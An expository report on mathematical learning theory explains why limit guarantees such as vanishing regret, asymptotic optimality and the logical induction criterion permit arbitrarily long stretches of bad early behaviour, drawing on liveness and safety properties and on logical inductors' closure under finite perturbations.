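# Why a guarantee of eventual convergence permits any behaviour over any finite beginning, and which conditions change that

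## What a guarantee "in the limit" says about an agent

In the mathematical theory of learning, a limit guarantee is a theorem that some measure of an agent's error or loss tends to zero as the number of steps grows, without giving a rate of convergence. For the most general kinds of learning agent, such theorems are often the strongest positive results researchers have. But an agent can satisfy one and still behave badly for its first billion steps, because the theorem concerns only what happens after some unspecified point.

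The standard comes from the philosophy of science. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) traces it to C. S. Peirce and calls the tradition convergentism, which assesses a method of inference by whether it converges to the truth across a range of possible scenarios. Agents also act, so the standard for them is whether they converge to good behaviour across the range of worlds they might be in.

### Agents, environments and histories

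The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. Formally, an environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. A policy is a function that takes a history and returns an action, or probabilities over actions.

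A policy in this sense already contains all the learning the agent will ever do. The policy is a fixed function, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that the behaviour it produces can change in kind as the history grows. "Do harm for a million steps, then act perfectly" is therefore a single policy, and so is "explore, then exploit".

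Many authors count losses instead of rewards, with 0 for the best outcome of a step and 1 for the worst. Either way, the sum over an endless future may be infinite, so theorists discount later steps. The most common scheme multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a constant below 1. The value of a policy at a given history is its expected discounted reward from that point on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Without this rescaling, the weights would keep shrinking from the first step onwards, so every policy's value would tend to zero and any two policies would look equally good in the limit. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry all but 1% of the weight.

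Each theorem also specifies an environment class, the set of environments in which it guarantees good behaviour. Multi-armed bandits form a small class in which the reward depends only on the current action, as with a row of slot machines. In the wider class of Markov decision processes, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Much of the work on general agents uses the class of all computable environments, those that a computer program could simulate.

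A theorem guarantees nothing about environments outside the class it covers. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a policy built for bandits. The policy takes the worse of two actions as long as the observations follow one particular pattern, and switches permanently to the better action once they deviate from it. The pattern soon breaks in any bandit, so the policy does well across the whole class, but it would take the worse action forever in an environment where the pattern never breaks.

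### Three guarantees

An agent can choose between two actions, one with a loss of 1 and the other with no loss. It knows this from the start but still takes the harmful action for N steps before switching permanently to the harmless one.

The plainest guarantee is that the loss itself vanishes. Writing ℓ(t) for the loss at step t:

ℓ(t) → 0 as t → ∞

The agent satisfies this guarantee because its loss is 0 from step N + 1 onwards. But the guarantee is useful only where an agent can reduce its loss to zero, as in some prediction problems, and not at a slot machine, where even the best player sometimes loses.

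Regret allows for that. It is the reward lost by comparison with the best policy in hindsight, added up over the steps. If R(T) is the regret after T steps, the guarantee is that the average regret vanishes:

R(T)/T → 0 as T → ∞

In the example the best policy loses nothing, so regret stops growing at step N, and from then on the average is N/T. If N is one million, the average loss is 100% at step one million, 10% at step ten million and 1% at step 100 million. At one step per second, the agent does uninterrupted harm for eleven and a half days and then has to behave faultlessly for about three years before the average falls to 1%. It still satisfies the guarantee, and it would also do so if N were one billion.

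The guarantee most common for general agents is asymptotic optimality, which compares values from wherever the agent now stands. Let hₜ be the history at step t, V(hₜ) the value of the agent's own policy from that history, and Vmax(hₜ) the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history:

Vmax(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

For the harmful agent with γ = 0.99, this gap stays above 0.99 while at least 459 harmful steps remain, then falls to zero and stays there. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes a strong version of the guarantee, in which the gap tends to zero in every environment of the class, from a weak one, in which only the gap's running average does. Under the weak version, an agent may make serious mistakes infinitely often, provided the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero.

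An agent's average regret can tend to zero even if its value gap does not. Leike describes a bandit with two arms, one always paying 1 and the other always paying 0, and a policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The policy makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, and its average regret tends to zero. Yet the value gap is at least 1 − γ at each of these infinitely many steps, so the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

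Conversely, an agent can meet the condition on the value gap but not the one on regret if it is in a trap, a situation that it cannot leave and in which its long-run reward is permanently lower. Its regret keeps growing at a steady pace, but its value gap is zero because the comparison starts from the present history and no policy could do better from inside the trap.

### "For every tolerance there is a time"

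The arrow in all three formulas means that for every positive tolerance ε, there is a time T after which the error stays below ε. This puts no limit on how late T can be. We can calculate T for the harmful agent because its definition includes N. For example, its average loss stays below 1% after step 100N. Someone who knew only that the agent satisfied the guarantee could not work out N or an upper bound on it, because the same theorem holds for every choice of N.

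A convergence rate, an explicit function that bounds the error at each step, would show by when the error must be small. Control engineers need to know when a machine will settle, so they have separate terms for different kinds of convergence. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts asymptotic convergence, where a system approaches its safe set as time goes to infinity, with finite-time convergence, which comes with an explicit settling time that depends on where the system starts. Fixed-time convergence gives one settling time for all starting points. Theorems about learning agents have a similar weakness, because the time T after which the guarantee holds may depend on the environment, which the agent does not know.

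For the same reason, the agent usually cannot tell whether it has reached time T. Leike considers an agent that explores until its policy is nearly as good as the best one, and only then exploits what it has learned. He rejects this scheme as invalid because checking the condition would require knowing the true environment.

Some learning theorists take the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, rather than as time goes to infinity, so the agent gives weight to an ever longer future. They call a class of environments learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that tends to zero in every environment of the class in this limit. The harmful agent meets this condition too. Its discounted loss, rescaled as before, is 1 − γᴺ, which goes to zero for any fixed N. With N at one million, the loss drops to 1% only when the agent's effective lifespan, 1/(1 − γ), reaches roughly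 100 million steps, the same figure as before.

A theorem can also apply at every step, rather than only in the limit. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make both kinds of claim about a proposed AI system whose core only predicts. Their accuracy claims are asymptotic in data and compute. Their safety theorem, which rests on assumptions about how training proceeds, guarantees that at every training step, the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two constants. They concede that nobody can directly compute either constant in practice, so they can't give a numerical value for the bound.

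### Right beliefs and wrong actions

Limit theorems about what an agent believes are separate from limit theorems about what it does. The harmful agent's beliefs about the harmful action are correct throughout, yet it still takes that action.

The difference also appears in agents that nobody designed to misbehave. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each environment in its class and revises these probabilities as it makes observations. If the true environment initially had positive probability, the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth. Its estimates for actions it does not take need not converge to the truth, because it receives no evidence about them. Leike presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau showing that, when the class contains all computable environments, there is an environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring after finitely many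 steps, having in effect judged its current strategy good enough. From then on, the agent predicts the results of its own strategy accurately but never discovers the better one, and its value stays exactly one half below the optimum.

Behaviour can also converge without full knowledge. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that the method's expected value gap tends to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. He notes that in some classes the agent still does not learn to predict what would happen under every other policy.

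That proof doesn't help forecast the early steps. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran working approximations of several such agents in a ten-by-ten grid with one hidden reward dispenser. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the dispenser before step 50. It made much slower early progress than an approximation of AIXI, the best-known Bayesian agent, which is not asymptotically optimal in general environments. A small grid can't test theorems about all computable environments, but in this experiment the agent with the better limit guarantee did worse at the start.

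The word "converge" can also be used without any standard of quality. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent's behaviour as converged once the number of internal states needed to produce its future behaviour can no longer fall. An agent that repeats a harmful action for ever needs one state, so it has converged from the start. The agent that stops after a million steps is easy to build, since it needs only a counter that fits in twenty bits of memory, and it converges when the harm ends.

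### Why anyone proves such theorems

Researchers have proved stronger guarantees for narrow classes of environments. For Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, Leike cites a regret bound of about dS√(At) after t steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the number of available actions, and d measures how long it takes, on average, to travel from one state to another. Dividing this bound by t gives a convergence rate for the average regret.

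The formula cannot be used without a value for S. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot whose conversation partner never returns to the same state. An agent in such an environment cannot learn by revisiting situations, and a theorem that covers it has to assume very little.

In one of Leike's examples, a corridor leads to a large reward. In one environment the corridor never opens, and in the others it opens at step 1, step 2, step 3, and so on. The agent can't tell these environments apart until the corridor opens. If a single waiting time T held for all of them at some small tolerance, the agent would have to be near-optimal as soon as the corridor opened, even if that happened a thousand steps after T with no sign that anything had changed. It could do this only by trying the corridor at every step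 from T onwards, which would mean giving up its ordinary reward for good in the environment where the corridor never opens. The waiting time therefore has to depend on the environment.

A limit theorem over so broad a class is still hard to prove, and it excludes some agents, such as the Bayesian agent that settles for half. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and it was unknown whether a randomised one could be until Cohen and colleagues constructed an example in 2019. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the first agent with a limit guarantee that builds no model of its environment. It proves that the agent's value gap is eventually no larger than a margin fixed beforehand, provided that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. A narrower class sometimes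 allows a slightly stronger guarantee. For deterministic environments, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) also bounds the number of steps at which the agent falls short by more than a given amount, but it leaves the stochastic case open.

Leike would have preferred finite guarantees, but concludes that they are impossible in the fully general setting without further assumptions. The remaining optimality notions are tail events, meaning that their truth does not depend on any finite number of steps. Under such a notion, "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy", as Leike puts it: it can do anything for any finite number of steps and still qualify as optimal if it behaves well afterwards.

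## Why any finite beginning fits the guarantee

A bad prefix is an initial stretch of steps in which an agent behaves badly. The claim that a limit guarantee permits bad prefixes of any length has two readings. In the agent version, for any number N, some agent satisfies the guarantee even though its first N steps are bad. In the world version, the agent is fixed, and for any N the environment class contains a world in which that agent's first N steps are bad.

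The agent version is much weaker when someone can read the agent's program, because they can check it for a counter that delays good behaviour for a million steps. Reading the program doesn't help with the world version, where the delay comes from the world.

### Joining a bad beginning to a good learner

The proof of the agent version splices a learner π that satisfies the guarantee in every environment of some class with any other policy σ, however harmful. The spliced agent follows σ for N steps, then erases its memory and follows π as if step N + 1 were step 1.

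Let μ be the true environment and h the history of those first N steps. From then on, π interacts with μₕ, the environment that responds to any later history h′ exactly as μ responds to h followed by h′. If μₕ belongs to the class, the theorem about π applies, and π's value gap in μₕ tends to zero. With discounting by a constant factor γ, the delay introduces a factor γᴺ, which rescaling cancels. The spliced agent's gap at step N + k therefore equals the gap π would have at step k if it had started in μₕ, so it also tends to zero. The argument works for any N and σ. In a random environment h is random too, but with finitely many actions, observations and rewards there are only finitely many histories of length N, and the argument applies to each of them.

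The memory is wiped, even though the first N steps may contain useful evidence, because the theorem about π covers only the histories that π itself produces. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) includes this restriction in its definition of asymptotic optimality. A learner that starts with the record of another policy's misconduct may be in a situation that its theorem does not cover.

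The argument requires μₕ to belong to the class. For bandits it does, because the slot machines are the same after N pulls as before. The remainder of a Markov decision process is the same process from a different starting state, so the class has to allow every starting state. The class of all computable environments also contains μₕ, because storing h as a constant in a program for μ gives a program for μₕ.

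The splice doesn't work for some classes of worlds. Suppose that in every world in the class, a signal at step 1 shows which of two levers will give reward from then on, and that π chooses its lever by that signal. After the splice, π takes over too late to receive the signal.

Even then, the agent version usually still holds, because one can enlarge the class. Adding what remains of each environment after each finite history keeps a countable class countable, since there are only countably many finite histories. Thompson sampling has a guarantee that covers any countable class containing the true environment, so it can run over the enlarged class and take over after any prefix.

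### What the bad prefix costs

The splice shows that the value gap closes. How much the agent loses in the meantime depends on how badly its early actions can damage what comes later.

In pure prediction, early forecasts can't affect the sequence being predicted. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call such environments passive. The splice doesn't need the memory wipe here, because a forecaster can run a good method in private, publish nonsense for N days, and then publish what the method recommends. From day N + 1 its forecasts are identical to those of a forecaster that followed the method from the start, and its total loss is larger by at most N. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, also fit this case, and they remain logical inductors after any change to their beliefs on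 finitely many days.

When actions do affect the world, the agent may have to undo the effects of its early actions. Ryabko and Hutter call a world recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still reach the best long-run average reward (strictly, the upper limit of that average). One of their constructions is an endless row of slot machines. Suppose the machine at the start always pays 1 and all the others pay nothing. The agent can play the machine in front of it, move one place up the row, or move one place down, and moving earns nothing. An agent that spends its first N steps walking up the row needs another N to walk back, so it loses 2N in total. If N is one million, the average loss falls to 1% after 200 million steps. The average loss still tends to zero, as it does after any one-off loss.

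A splice has to recover from its prefix only once, so it is enough that the reward lost in recovery is finite. Exploration can need a stronger condition, because a learner may have to keep testing rival hypotheses forever and lose reward recovering each time. Ryabko and Hutter therefore require worlds in which the reward lost in recovering from k bad steps becomes negligible relative to k. They show that this condition matters by constructing a countable family of worlds in which the loss can be as large as k, and in which no single policy reaches the best average in every world.

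Leike and colleagues make the cost explicit. Suppose that from step t₀ onwards the agent's discounted shortfall, compared with a policy that acted well from the start, stays below ε. Then its regret after m steps is at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

where H is the number of steps ahead that carry all but a fraction ε of the discount weight at step m. The waiting time t₀ enters as a lump sum, as if the agent had lost everything at each of those steps. Take a bandit with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and a wasted first million steps. After 100 million steps the bound is about 1.99 million, or 2% per step, and roughly half of that comes from the bad prefix. As m grows, the prefix's share of the average shrinks to nothing.

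Leike and colleagues need their own recoverability condition to get from the value gap to regret. It compares an agent that follows the worst policy up to step t and then switches to the best one with an agent that acts well throughout, and requires the difference in their prospects to tend to zero as t grows. This is demanding when γ is constant, because the agent's planning horizon stays the same length while the amount of past bad behaviour it may have to repair keeps growing.

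The condition fails in a world with traps. If σ leads the agent into a trap, the spliced agent still satisfies asymptotic optimality, which concerns only what follows the present history, but its average regret no longer tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter note that their definitions count an agent as optimal even if it actively steers itself into an inescapable "hell" state. They regard this as apparently unavoidable when learning in worlds that do not let an agent return to where it was.

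Vanishing average regret, by contrast, does rule out prefixes that end in a trap. But over a broad class of worlds no learner can guarantee it. If two worlds have the trap behind opposite actions, an agent that can't tell them apart can't be sure of avoiding it in both. Ryabko and Hutter therefore use a lower benchmark, which is the best average reward still attainable in each world after the worst possible beginning. They give conditions under which a single policy attains at least that much in every world of a countable class. If a world contains a trap that gives no reward, its benchmark is zero, and every agent meets it.

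### One fixed agent, and a world for every delay

The world version comes from the order of two phrases in the guarantee. A pointwise guarantee has this form:

for every environment μ and every tolerance ε, there is a time T such that the error in μ stays below ε from T onwards

A uniform guarantee moves the environment to the other side of T:

for every tolerance ε, there is a time T such that, for every environment μ, the error in μ stays below ε from T onwards

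In the pointwise form T may depend on μ, and in an infinite class the values of T may have no upper limit.

Sequence prediction gives a small example. Let the class consist of all sequences of 0s and 1s that contain only finitely many 1s. The predictor that always predicts 0 satisfies the pointwise guarantee, because every sequence in the class eventually consists of 0s alone. But on a sequence that begins with N 1s, it gets the first N digits wrong. For any deterministic predictor, however clever, the class contains a sequence whose first N digits are each the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the digits before, and whose later digits are all 0. The predictor gets every one of the first N digits of this sequence wrong. Randomising helps only a little, because a sequence that starts with whichever digit the predictor is less likely to predict at each of the first N steps keeps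 its chance of error at one half or more throughout those steps.

If the class contained every sequence of 0s and 1s, the same construction could go on forever. Ryabko and Hutter use this to show that no policy can learn that class. A policy can learn the smaller class, but no single deadline holds for every sequence in it.

The same structure appears in the philosophy of induction. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, discusses an inquirer who observes ravens and asks whether all ravens are black, on the assumption that if a nonblack raven exists, one will eventually turn up. The obvious method is to answer yes until a nonblack raven appears. This method converges to the truth in every possible world, but if the first nonblack raven is number N + 1, it gives N wrong answers first. No method can be right in every world by a fixed observation T, because after T black ravens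 it would have to answer both yes, in case all ravens are black, and no, in case the next one is white. Lin concludes that every method for this problem converges arbitrarily late in some worlds, or never converges in them, and that "no epistemology can help us escape it". He accepts pointwise convergence here because no method can do better in that respect.

The agent version of the claim can hold when the world version fails. In a finite class of deterministic worlds, a pointwise guarantee for a deterministic agent is also uniform, because the largest of the finitely many waiting times, T, works for every world. The world version therefore fails for that agent. The agent version still holds, because adding a bad prefix of length N to the agent produces a new agent with a uniform guarantee and a waiting time of T + N. Uniformity protects against bad prefixes only when the theorem also gives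 a value for T. In statistics, the world version appears in theorems about arbitrarily slow learning, where every method has some distribution on which it improves as slowly as one likes.

### Liveness and safety

Computer scientists ran into a similar problem when they tried to state what a program that runs indefinitely ought to do. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. They define two kinds of property:

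- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole sequence in P.

Safety properties are finitely refutable, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. A standard example is that two processes never use the same resource at once. If they do, the violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. Termination, by contrast, is a liveness property, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop.

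Convergence is a liveness property, because any finite list of losses can be continued so that the loss tends to zero. Appending zeros for ever does this, and the average loss then tends to zero too. Any other sequence that tends to zero would also work. Alpern and Schneider call a property absolutely live if at least one sequence has it and adding any finite beginning to such a sequence preserves it. This is the splicing argument without the agent and its environment.

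One of their proofs uses two sets of sequences, those that end in an unbroken run of the state *a* and those that end in an unbroken run of *b*. Both sets are liveness properties, and they have no member in common. If *a* stands for a harmless step and *b* for a harmful one, any finite record of an agent's behaviour is compatible both with good behaviour for ever after and with harm for ever after. The record therefore can't confirm or refute convergence, even if it contains a million steps that are all harmless or all harmful.

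A finite record can establish some liveness properties. For example, once a program stops, an observer knows that it terminates. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) sets out a classification by Peled and Havelund with one class for properties that no finite record can refute and another for properties that no finite record can establish. Convergence belongs to both. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies a logic for monitoring running systems in which the verdict on a finite record is true, false or undecided. For convergence, the verdict would remain undecided however long the monitor ran.

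By design, these definitions do not depend on where a sequence came from. Lamport explains in *Liveness* that someone who knows which algorithm is running may be able to infer that it will never reach a certain state, even though observation alone could not show this. Knowledge of the world can support similar inferences. An observer who knows that an agent has just entered a permanent trap knows that its average regret will not vanish, because the agent can no longer achieve the losses needed to bring the average down to zero. But the value gap can still close, since switching to the best remaining policy closes it from any history.

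In this report, a "bad prefix" is an initial stretch of bad behaviour, whether or not it refutes anything. The term has a different meaning in program verification, where Kupferman and Vardi's *Model Checking of Safety Properties* defines it as a finite beginning that already refutes the property in question. Convergence has no bad prefixes in that sense, so even a million steps of harm would not count as one.

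Lamport defends liveness properties against the complaint that they are useless because they give no deadline. He agrees that "the program stops within a billion years" is a safety property and that "the program eventually stops" is not, but he thinks the weaker statement is still worth proving. A program that never stops won't stop within a billion years either, so a failed proof can expose a real fault. Understanding why a program eventually stops can also help an engineer judge whether it stops soon enough. Both points carry over to learning agents. The theorem that some Bayesian agents end up with half the attainable value is useful because it identifies a permanent failure, but meeting the guarantee shows only that an agent doesn't fail forever.

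### Which finite histories a condition forbids

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues have since given a machine-checked proof. The safety part contains every sequence whose finite beginnings are all compatible with the property, so it excludes exactly the sequences that the property rules out in finite time. For convergence, the safety part contains every sequence, so convergence forbids no finite beginning. We can test any stronger condition on a learning agent by asking which finite histories it forbids.

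A condition can require the error at step t to be at most r(t), where r is an explicit function. Such a condition is finitely refutable, because a single step with error above the bound refutes it, and it guarantees convergence if r(t) tends to zero. But it can still leave early behaviour unrestricted. If the error never exceeds 1 and r(t) = 100/√t, the bound is at least 1 for the first 10,000 steps, so the agent can do anything during them.

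A cap of M on the total number of mistakes is also finitely refutable, because mistake number M + 1 violates it. The cap doesn't restrict when the permitted mistakes occur, so they could all come at the start or after a billion correct steps. Without a specified M, "only finitely many mistakes" is a liveness property again, and the splice satisfies it.

The condition that performance never gets worse is also finitely refutable, because the first decline violates it. It applies to the agent's expected performance, which an analyst has to calculate or estimate over many runs, since luck can make rewards fall in a single run. A related condition for methods of inquiry is Lin's "stable" convergence, which requires that a method never abandon the true hypothesis once it has output it. This excludes a method that answers no to the first N black ravens and yes to later ones until a nonblack raven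 appears. That method converges in every world, but if a white raven appears after the switch to yes, the method had the right answer at the beginning and abandoned it. However, an agent that does maximal harm at each of its first N steps never gets worse during those steps, so a ban on decline does not exclude it.

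## Logical inductors: ruined beliefs on any finite number of days

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an ideal Bayesian has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, because the axioms of arithmetic imply both. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners that need time to work such things out, and gives an algorithm that meets it. A published theorem shows that a reasoner that meets the standard still meets it after its beliefs on any finite number of days are replaced with bad ones.

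### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Each day, a reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems as it proves them. In the standard example, the theorems are those of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and by day n the process has output every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should assign high probabilities to many of these theorems long before the process outputs them.

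Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at those prices. A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy determines how many shares to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n.

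The function has to be continuous, because otherwise some sentences would have no workable price. One example is a sentence that states that its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is true, so traders should buy, and at 50 cents it is false, so they should sell. A trader with a continuous strategy who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

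The axioms leave some sentences undecided, so shares in those sentences never pay out. A trader's net worth is therefore calculated in every "plausible world", meaning every assignment of truth values that is consistent, under the rules of propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

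Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day t, the trader never has more than t/2 dollars at risk. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, and the market is not a logical inductor. But if the price rises to $1 after a million days, the trader's winnings stop at half a million dollars, which is not exploitation. Exploitation requires winnings that grow without end, so the ban on it, like a limit guarantee, does not constrain prices over any finite number of days.

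Many results follow from this criterion. The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution. If the late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. All of these results describe either the limit or what happens after some unspecified day.

### Why a ruined day changes nothing

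In Theorem 4.6.1 (closure under finite perturbations), Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets' prices agree on all but finitely many days and one market is a logical inductor, so is the other. In their example, someone ruins a logical inductor's beliefs on day 23 by setting the price of every sentence to zero, including sentences that the deductive process has already published. The market is still a logical inductor, and it would be even if all its prices had been zero from day 1 to day one million.

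The proof turns any trader that exploits the ruined market into one that exploits the original. Suppose T exploits the ruined market, and the two markets have the same prices from day N onwards. T may trade differently in the original market, even long after day N, because its strategy can refer to old prices. For example, it might buy a number of shares each day equal to the price of some sentence on day 1. The proof therefore builds a new trader, T′, by replacing every reference in T's strategy to a price before day N with the price from the ruined market. From day N onwards, T′ makes the same trades that T makes in the ruined market, at the same prices.

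Before day N the two traders may earn different amounts, but the difference comes from finitely many trades, so it is at most some constant C. On every later day, and in every plausible world, the net worth of T′ stays within C of the net worth of T. If T exploits the ruined market, its net worth is bounded below but not above. The same is then true of T′, so T′ exploits the original market. No efficient trader can do this if the original market is a logical inductor, so no efficient trader exploits the ruined market either.

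The constant C can be very large, since it includes everything the trader won during the ruined days. Its size doesn't matter because exploitation depends only on whether the winnings are finite.

T′ has to include the ruined prices in its own program, which puts a condition on the theorem. The condition is met when only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on each ruined day, as in any list of beliefs a reasoner could write out, or when the prices follow a simple rule such as "every price is zero". Garrabrant and colleagues state the theorem for all markets, including those that price infinitely many sentences in one day, but it can fail for such markets. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". A long enough calculation settles each χₙ, and a logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents. Suppose the day-1 price of every χₙ is changed to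 its truth value. On day n, a trader can then look up the day-1 price of χₙ and bet on the right answer at roughly even odds, making one bet at a time to limit its risk. The trader keeps winning forever, even though the altered market differs from a logical inductor only on day 1. This exception requires infinitely many prices on that day, so it doesn't rule out any finite record of beliefs.

The theorem keeps the later prices fixed, but if an algorithm computes today's prices from its own past prices, bad early prices might distort later ones. LIA, the explicit algorithm in *Logical Induction*, does use its past prices, but it recovers. On each day n, it combines the first n traders on a fixed list into one "trading firm" and searches for prices at which the firm's trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. If someone overwrites LIA's prices for the first million days, the firm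 may make a large but finite profit, but its later gains add up to less than $1. The firm would exploit the market if any efficient trader did, but its total gains are bounded, so the market is still a logical inductor.

Like plain convergence, then, the logical induction criterion forbids no finite history of beliefs.

### What "in a timely manner" means

Garrabrant and colleagues often write that logical inductors learn a pattern "in a timely manner". The phrase has a technical meaning. It applies to a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can generate efficiently, with a target probability pₙ for each. Writing Pₙ(φₙ) for the price of the nth sentence on day n, the market assigns the targets in a timely manner if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that

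|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N

After day N, a logical inductor can give true sentences high prices long before they are proved. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run on larger inputs, and let φₙ be the sentence that it does so on input n. Suppose the deductive process can confirm φₙ only by running the program, which takes until day 2ⁿ. A reasoner that waits for proofs would accept the hundredth sentence after about 10³⁰ days. For all large enough n, a logical inductor gives φₙ a price near $1 by day n, so its lead over deduction grows with n.

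This improves on convergence sentence by sentence. A reasoner could price everything at zero and raise each sentence to $1 when its proof appears. It would be right about every theorem in the limit, but it would never price a theorem at $1 before the proof appeared. Pairing sentence n with day n is only a convention. Sentences 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on also form an efficiently generated sequence, so the inductor eventually accepts sentence n² by day n.

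But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the definition places no limit on N, and warn that convergence may take a very long time. If the first million days are ruined, the inductor prices sentence n at zero on day n for each of those days, and it still learns the pattern in a timely manner.

The delay can also come from the pattern instead of the inductor, which is the world version of the problem. An unruined inductor may give nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences each day, as LIA does. On any given day, almost every theorem then has a price of zero because the inductor has not reached it yet. We can choose N such theorems, one for each of the first N days, and follow them with any efficiently generated sequence of theorems. The whole sequence is still efficiently generated because a program can store the first N theorems. The inductor learns this sequence in a timely manner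 after being completely wrong about each of the first N theorems on the day assigned to it.

### No computable deadline for belief in theorems

A deadline for a logical inductor is a function f such that, for every theorem φ and every tolerance ε, the price of φ stays above 1 − ε on all days after f(φ, ε). Deadlines exist because the price of every theorem converges to $1. However, *Logical Induction* proves (Proposition 5.5.1) that if a logical inductor's axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs, no program can compute a deadline for it.

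The proof supposes that a program does compute a deadline f, and uses it to decide whether an arbitrary sentence φ is provable. It runs two searches in parallel:

- The first search looks for a proof of φ. If it finds one, the answer is "provable".
- The second search goes through all pairs of whole numbers b and n, looking for a case where day n is past the deadline f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on that day is still 1 − 1/b or less. If it finds one, the answer is "not provable".

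If φ is provable, the first search eventually succeeds, and the second never does because a theorem meets all its deadlines. If φ is not provable, the first search runs for ever. Another theorem about logical inductors, called non-dogmatism, guarantees that the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a limit strictly below $1. For a large enough b, the price is therefore below 1 − 1/b from some day onwards, so the second search finds a suitable pair.

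So one of the two searches always stops with a correct answer. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability for axioms this strong. Programs can check proofs and compute the inductor's prices, so f must be the part that no program can compute.

The result holds for any deadline formula that a computer can evaluate, however generous. For example, if the deadline for a theorem of k characters to reach a price of 1 − 1/b is day 10^(k + b), some theorem will miss it for some b. Infinitely many deadlines will be missed under any such formula, because if there were only finitely many exceptions, a programmer could write later deadlines for them into the formula, and then none would be missed, which the result rules out.

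The proof uses only three facts about the prices: a program can compute them, they tend to $1 for theorems, and their limits are below $1 for all other sentences. Any reasoner whose prices have these properties has the same problem. A reasoner could get a deadline by giving up the third property. For example, if it priced every sentence at $1, it would believe all theorems from day 1, but it would also believe every false sentence.

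Theorem 4.6.1 shows that a logical inductor can be late by any margin. Proposition 5.5.1 applies to every logical inductor, even the best, but it does not rule out deadlines for narrower families of sentences, such as those with a known limit on the length of their proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the computing time an inductor uses each day and the speed at which its prices converge, but they leave its size as an open problem.

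### The dispute over limit results

Critics have argued that the criterion is too weak to identify good reasoning, because we can know that an algorithm is a logical inductor without knowing anything about its output by any particular date. They compare two ways of solving an equation. Newton's method improves a guess step by step, while a cruder program tries all fractions in an arbitrary order and keeps the best so far. Both converge under suitable conditions, but only Newton's method is useful, so its usefulness must come from something other than convergence.

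They make a similar point about LIA's list of traders. Suppose LIA stopped adding traders after the first 10¹⁰⁰. The proofs of the limit theorems would fail, because they require every efficient trader to join the firm eventually. But prices would stay the same for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, so nobody would ever see a difference. So if LIA's prices are any good within a human lifetime, that can't be because LIA satisfies the full criterion.

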